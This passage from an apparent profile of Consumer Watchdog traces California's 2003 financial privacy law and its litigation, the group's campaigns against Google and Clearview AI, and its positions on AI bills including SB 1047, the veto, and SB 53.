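The security risk was probably small. The Ventura County Star's *Banks, insurance companies reluctantly OK privacy bill* said Court had published the last four digits, which companies often use to check identity, but the group's announcement shows the first four. At that time, the first three digits of a Social Security number mostly indicated where a person had applied for it.

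His defense against the charge of intimidation is weaker. According to the announcement itself, the committee could reconsider the bill as early as the following Monday. The legislators could therefore still vote on it, and they could see from the headline what happened to politicians who stopped it. This was certainly pressure, though calling it extortion is an exaggeration.

### How an unfiled petition moved the legislature

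By August, Larsen's campaign had more than 600,000 signatures for an initiative stricter than SB 1. It would have required an opt-in for all sharing, even between affiliates. The coalition behind it, Californians for Privacy Now, gave the legislature until August 19 to pass an acceptable bill; otherwise, it would file the petitions for the March 2004 ballot.

This kind of threat works because both sides can gain from a settlement. The industry could avoid a campaign costing tens of millions of dollars and a law that legislators couldn't easily soften later. The coalition could get most of what it wanted without risking a loss at the polls. The deadline mattered because, at the time, backers couldn't withdraw a measure once it had qualified, so the banks had to bargain before the coalition filed. The banks also had to believe the measure could win, and the 600,000 signatures helped convince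 them.

A court ruling gave the industry another reason to settle. In July a federal judge in Oakland ruled that local governments could restrict what banks shared with outside companies, but that only Congress could regulate sharing between affiliates. Banks could now face different rules in 58 counties and hundreds of cities, according to consumer advocates in the Sacramento Bee's *Groups, lawmakers cut financial privacy deal*. SB 1 would replace these with one statewide rule. The bill was also easier to accept because a court might strike down its key provisions, as the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering explained to clients in *California Enacts Restrictive Financial Privacy Law* (2003).

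The two sides announced a deal on August 14. The legislature approved it by the deadline, the coalition dropped its initiative, and Davis signed the bill on August 27. Court had attacked the compromise for further weakening an already watered-down bill, saying it had "more water than substance." After Davis signed it, Court called it the strongest privacy law in the nation and said "we have to support it."

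Accounts differ on how much the stunt contributed. Consumer Watchdog's *Passing Financial Privacy Legislation*, an excerpt from Court's later manual, says that it drew media attention to the legislators and that the bill was revived later that year. Speier and other consumer advocates credited the initiative instead. Gail Hillebrand of Consumers Union, who took part in the negotiations, told the Sacramento Bee that the deal came when it did because it was time to "fish or cut bait on the initiative." The coalition, Californians for Privacy Now, quoted Larsen and six other advocates in its victory statement, *California Legislature Enacts Toughest Financial Privacy Protections In The Nation* (2003), but nobody from Court's group.

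Court thought that Davis wanted a success before the October recall election. That might explain the governor's enthusiasm, but the signatures explain why the banks backed down when they did. The same thing happened in 2018, when the developer Alastair Mactaggart withdrew a privacy initiative after the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act.

### What the law required and what survived

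The 2003 law gave customers different rights depending on who received their data:

| Recipient of the data | Federal law in 2003 | Larsen's initiative | SB 1 as signed | SB 1 after the 2008 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside company | Opt-out | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in |
| Affiliate | No choice | Opt-in | Opt-out | Opt-out, except for credit-report-type information |
| Closely related affiliate | No choice | Opt-in | No choice | No choice |

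An affiliate counted as closely related if it was wholly owned, had the same regulator, worked in the same line of business and shared a brand. A bank could therefore pass data to a sister bank of the same name without asking, but not to its stockbroking arm. There were exceptions for joint marketing with other financial companies and for services such as printing and data processing. Companies had to send customers a yearly notice of their choices. Penalties were up to $2,500 per violation, capped at a total of $500,000 for negligence but uncapped for reckless or intentional violations.

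The banks sued over the affiliate rules, relying on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that overrides state rules on some sharing between affiliates. Court had gone to Washington on the day of the signing to campaign against keeping that override. To make his point, he announced that he had bought more Social Security numbers, including those of the attorney general and the director of the CIA (Mark, 2003, *Consumer Advocate Taps Net for Top Fed SSNs*). Congress kept the override in December 2003.

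A district judge upheld California's law, SB 1, in June 2004. The federal banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then joined the banks in asking the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service. The court largely did so in 2005. It held that federal law overrode SB 1 wherever affiliates shared the kind of information found in consumer reports, such as a person's "credit worthiness, credit standing, credit capacity," as JURIST's *California privacy law ruling [9th Circuit]* (2005) quotes the opinion. The lower court then concluded that no part of the affiliate opt-out survived and blocked it entirely.

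In September 2008 the Ninth Circuit disagreed by two votes to one and restored the opt-out for everything else (Proskauer, *California's Financial Information Privacy Act Affiliate Sharing Provisions Narrowly Survive Complete Preemption*, 2008). Customers could again stop a bank from telling its affiliates about, for example, their savings accounts or buying habits (Ozer, *Important Ninth Circuit Ruling for California Privacy Rights*, 2008). The dispute never involved the opt-in rule for outside companies, which Court had defended in his op-ed.

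### Inside Google

Court next campaigned against Google over privacy. He worked with John Simpson, a journalist turned consumer advocate, on the Inside Google project, which had a grant from the Rose Foundation, a California charity. They complained that Google tracked people without their explicit permission, an objection similar to the one against the banks. They never took a measure against the company to the ballot, so they had to rely on publicity and on regulators in Washington.

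Google allegedly tried to persuade the Rose Foundation to stop funding the project. If so, it made the kind of mistake that Court's manual tells activists to exploit, because a large company looks bad when it tries to cut off a small critic's funding.

In May 2010 Google admitted that its Street View cars, which photograph streets for its maps, had also recorded data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. That July, Consumer Watchdog checked the Wi-Fi at the home of Representative Jane Harman, a California Democrat, to see whether the cars could have picked up her data. Such a test can show that a network is open, but not that Google recorded anything from it. The FTC closed its inquiry into Street View in October 2010 without a penalty. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Google $25,000 in 2012 for impeding its investigation, and in 2013 the company paid $7 million to settle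 with 38 states and the District of Columbia. Google's own admission can explain these inquiries and payments, and no evidence links them to the Harman test.

The group's most notorious stunt was a cartoon shown in Times Square in the summer of 2010, which portrayed Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, as an ice cream man who gathers data about the children on his route. Some technology writers criticized the group, with reason. A man luring children with ice cream suggests something much worse than targeted advertising, although Google's exchange of free services for data is a fair target for satire. The cartoon brought attention, and CNET called the group "Google's loudest critic" in a profile that year. In a second video, in 2011, the group demanded that Schmidt testify before Congress. He did so that September, but at a Senate antitrust hearing, after the senators in charge had pressed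 Google to send a top executive.

Consumer Watchdog had more visible success with "do not track," a browser setting for telling websites not to record what a person does online. Other privacy groups had proposed a version to the FTC in 2007. On December 1, 2010, David Vladeck, the agency's consumer protection chief, recognized Consumer Watchdog's work at a conference in Washington and, the same day, announced that the FTC would recommend such a feature for every browser. This public recognition is only modest evidence of the group's influence, but it is stronger than any evidence for its other Google campaigns.

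The major browsers added the setting within about two years, but websites didn't have to obey it, and most ignored it. In 2015 Consumer Watchdog asked the FCC to make companies such as Google and Facebook comply, and the commission refused.

Some accounts also credit the group with privacy fixes in Google's Chrome browser, a dashboard where users could see their data, and encryption for Gmail and search, all introduced in 2009 and 2010. The link is unproven. A likelier explanation for the Gmail change is an attack from China on Google's systems, which Google disclosed just before it made encryption the default in January 2010. Security researchers had also asked for the change in an open letter in June 2009.

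The same accounts mention Google's 2011 settlement with the FTC, which addressed problems Consumer Watchdog had raised. But that case concerned Buzz, a social network that exposed some Gmail users' contacts, and followed a complaint from another group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

Under the 2011 settlement, Google promised not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2012 the FTC accused it of breaking that promise by placing tracking cookies on Apple's Safari browser after telling users it wouldn't. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting liability. Consumer Watchdog asked the judge, Susan Illston, to reject the deal, and she let it file a brief as a friend of the court, which can offer arguments but isn't a party to the case. The group didn't have the powers it has as an intervenor in insurance cases, so it could only argue that the penalty was too small and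 that Google shouldn't be able to deny wrongdoing. The first point was hard to dispute, since Google took in about $38 billion in 2011, or $22.5 million roughly every five hours. Illston approved the settlement that November.

In July 2015 Consumer Watchdog filed an FTC complaint against Google over the "right to be forgotten." Europe's highest court had ruled a year earlier that people could ask search engines to remove outdated or irrelevant results about them. The group argued that it was unfair and deceptive for Google to boast of protecting privacy while denying Americans the same right. The FTC took no public action. An American version of the right would face serious First Amendment objections because it would restrict links to lawful and accurate information.

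In June 2015, before the complaint, Google announced that it would remove links to sexual images posted without the subject's consent. In 2022 it began to accept requests to remove home addresses and phone numbers, a much narrower right than the European one. There is no evidence that the complaint, made seven years earlier, influenced that change.

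## Consumer Watchdog's work on artificial intelligence and OpenAI

Consumer Watchdog came to artificial intelligence through data privacy, and Court has had little visible part in the work. Ryan Mellino, a staff attorney, wrote the group's report on face recognition. Justin Kloczko, a former newspaper reporter who writes about technology for the group, set out its views on AI bills. Court's official Consumer Watchdog biography lists technology companies among his targets but doesn't mention AI. The group's home page, *California and National Consumer Advocacy*, has a heading for privacy but none for AI.

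### The complaint against Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells face recognition software to police and other government agencies. It copies photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them, and its software measures the geometry of each face, such as the space between the eyes. When a customer uploads a photo, the software finds pictures with similar measurements and links to the pages they came from. By late 2023 the company had collected more than 40 billion images, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Alert Clearview AI*.

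On November 28, 2023, Mellino and his colleague Benjamin Powell asked California's attorney general and its privacy agency to stop Clearview AI. Their letter and report, Consumer Watchdog's *Take Action Against Clearview AI’s Flagrant Violations of California Law* (2023), rest mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people tell a business to stop selling their data. Mellino argued that Clearview couldn't honor such a request because it gathers photos automatically, without knowing whose they are. The law also requires opt-in consent for anyone under 16, and Clearview doesn't ask children or their parents for it. Mellino and Powell also argued that police use of the software threatened constitutional rights, partly because face recognition may be least accurate for African Americans.

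The group wrote to regulators because individuals can sue under the privacy act only over data breaches. It also had few other options. A three-year state moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras had expired at the start of 2023, and two bills to replace it had stalled. In 2022 Clearview had settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois law and agreed to stop selling to most private businesses nationwide, but it could still sell to the police in California.

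Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, denied the allegations. Ng quoted him in Politico's *Call to Investigate Clearview AI* as saying that the company blocks images of Californians who have opted out "from any subsequent collection." He complained of "numerous serious inaccuracies" in Biometric Update's *California watchdog has strong words for Clearview, but CEO says they’re mistaken*.

Mellino replied on the Consumer Watchdog blog in 2024. Clearview asks people who opt out for a photo, so that it can find their pictures, and promises to delete it afterwards. Mellino asked how the company could then recognize the same face if it appeared again. The question is fair, but it doesn't prove that Clearview was lying. The company could delete the photo and keep the facial measurements, though it would then be holding biometric data about someone who had asked it not to.

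Mellino had a stronger case on children. Ton-That said that Clearview has no information about the age of anyone in its photos. Mellino pointed out that anyone can see that an eight-year-old is a child, and that Clearview advertises its usefulness in child exploitation cases. Under the privacy act, a company that willfully disregards a person's age can't claim not to know it.

Both regulators declined to comment to Politico. The group asked the public to send complaints to the privacy agency, but neither regulator is known to have acted against Clearview as a result.

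### Driverless trucks and biased algorithms

In 2024 Kloczko followed a group of technology bills through the legislature. One of them, AB 1949, would have helped with the Clearview problem by protecting minors' data even when a company didn't know their ages. The California Chamber of Commerce and others objected, and the bill's author agreed to restore the requirement that a company actually know a person's age.

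Labor unions backed another bill, AB 2286, which would have required a trained human operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,001 pounds. In Consumer Watchdog's *As Washington Stalls, CA Legislature Advances A Number of Tech and Privacy*, Kloczko argued that robotaxis had to begin with a safety driver on board while heavy trucks did not. That was misleading, because California didn't yet allow self-driving vehicles of that size to test on public roads. The bill would have set the terms for allowing them on those roads.

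Kloczko had a stronger case on AB 3061, which would have made companies report crashes, traffic violations and other failures of their driverless cars to the state. A Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in 2023, and the company failed to disclose the footage to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

Kloczko's view of AB 2930 changed over the year. The bill dealt with software that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or a college place. Companies would have had to assess whether their systems discriminated, and the state's Civil Rights Department could have investigated complaints. In the spring he described the bill as a way to stop bias. By the summer, in Consumer Watchdog's *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*, he warned that technology companies seemed to have helped write it.

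Workday, which sells personnel software, circulated a confidential model bill to lawmakers around the country, and similar wording appeared in bills in California and at least five other states. One passage covered only tools that a company had "specifically developed and marketed" or modified to be the controlling factor in a decision. Kloczko worried that a company could avoid liability by saying its product was never made specifically for that purpose. A Workday lobbyist said in the press release announcing the California bill that the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development."

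This wording was a loophole, though a company's help with drafting doesn't make a bill bad. Kloczko acknowledged that the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had already removed the wording. He also objected to a newer amendment that kept the companies' assessments out of public records. AB 2930 never became law.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The group's most ambitious position on AI was its support for SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered only the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some models that developers made by retraining them. No model was publicly known to meet these two thresholds when legislators were debating the bill.

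The aim was to prevent what the bill called critical harm. This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed on its own. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) sets out the main duties as they stood in June 2024:

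- Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down.
- Before using or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release it.
- The developer had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit.
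- Employees who told the attorney general about violations had protection from retaliation.

Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power had to identify customers who might be training such a model. A new state office would oversee the system, but only the attorney general could sue a developer.

Kloczko defended the bill by comparing AI with social media. He argued that if the law had required companies like Facebook to show 20 years ago that their products were safe, it might have prevented damage to elections and people's mental health. The comparison supports acting before an industry is too big to control, but it doesn't fit this bill well. Facebook was a small college website 20 years earlier, so a law aimed at the most expensive products would have missed it. Damage to elections or mental health also wouldn't have counted as critical harm.

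### The opponents' case

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for several trade associations, argued that the bill punished developers for failing to foresee how other people would use their models. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be held responsible. Kloczko repeated Wiener's answer that people can already sue developers under ordinary liability law, and that a company that tests its models properly is less likely to lose. That is true, but the bill would have added large state penalties on top of private lawsuits. In the final version, those penalties applied when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

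Opponents also said that the bill would hurt start-ups. Kloczko answered that most companies would never train a model costing $100 million. This is convincing, since a company that can spend that much on one model hardly needs protection as a small business. He answered the claim that innovation would move to China by saying that California had regulated technology for decades without losing its lead. This argument is weaker, because none of the earlier rules resembled this one.

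He was too quick to dismiss the fear that developers might go to jail. At that stage the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly lied to the state could in theory have faced criminal charges. Legislators removed the criminal penalty in August.

Some of the industry's complaints were justified, and legislators addressed them. An early version of the bill exempted developers from most of the duties if they could show that a model was harmless, but they had to do so before training the model, when they couldn't yet test it. The committee removed that exemption. It also limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, because developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

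Kloczko's best argument was that the bill largely required what AI companies had already promised to do voluntarily. "This bill is calling their bluff," he wrote. The committee's staff agreed that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers claimed to follow. Turning the promises into law would have little effect on a company that meant to keep them, except that it could no longer change its mind.

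Consumer Watchdog sent a letter supporting the bill, but its part in the campaign was small. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill, and Consumer Watchdog wasn't on the committee's June list of supporters.

### The veto

The bill passed the legislature at the end of August. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Newsom to veto it. Its *Request for Veto* (2024) complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and "kill switches." Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

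The group's main selling point for the bill, stressed by Kloczko, was that it applied only to the biggest models. Newsom said that this could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected, as the chamber had, that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. The first objection is an odd reason for having no law at all, since covering some dangerous models is still better than covering none. The second would be more serious if the bill were about everyday uses of AI rather than weapons and cyberattacks.

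Kloczko responded the next day in Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*. He wrote that the veto of SB 1047 "stings the most," but that Newsom had also vetoed the bills on minors' data, driverless trucks and driverless car reports, as well as one that would have made browsers offer a single setting for opting out of data sales. (Newsom signed a similar bill a year later.) Kloczko acknowledged that the governor had signed 17 other AI bills, including one that made developers disclose information about their training data.

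Kloczko was less fair about the experts whom Newsom had asked for advice. He described the task force as a professor who had opposed the bill and founded an AI start-up. He evidently meant Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, but she was one of three leaders, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The announcement that Kloczko was criticizing quoted all three (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024).

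### SB 53

The experts published their report in June 2025, and Wiener used it for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praised its "commonsense guardrails." It has been in force since January 2026. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, it works mainly through disclosure:

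| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Prevent critical harm, and release no model with an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
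| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train could have reached $10 million. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks.

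The new law still does much of what Kloczko wanted when he wrote about calling the companies' bluff. A large developer can choose its own safety rules, but the attorney general can seek penalties if it breaks them. The AI company Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason, saying it would stop competitors from cutting back their safety programs to get ahead.

Consumer Watchdog's position on SB 53 is unclear. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists dozens of supporters and several opponents as of that September, but does not include Consumer Watchdog in either list.

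### OpenAI

The group's clearest criticism of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is in Kloczko's article on the veto. He named it among the companies that had lobbied the governor against SB 1047, and accused Newsom of listening to "the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world." OpenAI had openly opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should set the rules on the most serious AI risks. Kloczko also listed Anthropic, but that was out of date. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill, and after legislators made many of them, it told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

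Consumer Watchdog doesn't appear to have followed this with a campaign against OpenAI like the one it ran against Google. Public Citizen, a separate group that Ralph Nader founded, pressed California's attorney general over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. News stories that call Public Citizen a "consumer watchdog" can lead readers to confuse the two groups.

Court's other work for Consumer Watchdog in May and June 2026 included testimony to a state senate committee about oil refineries and an article, written with Will Pletcher, opposing Uber-backed federal legislation that would limit lawsuits against the company.
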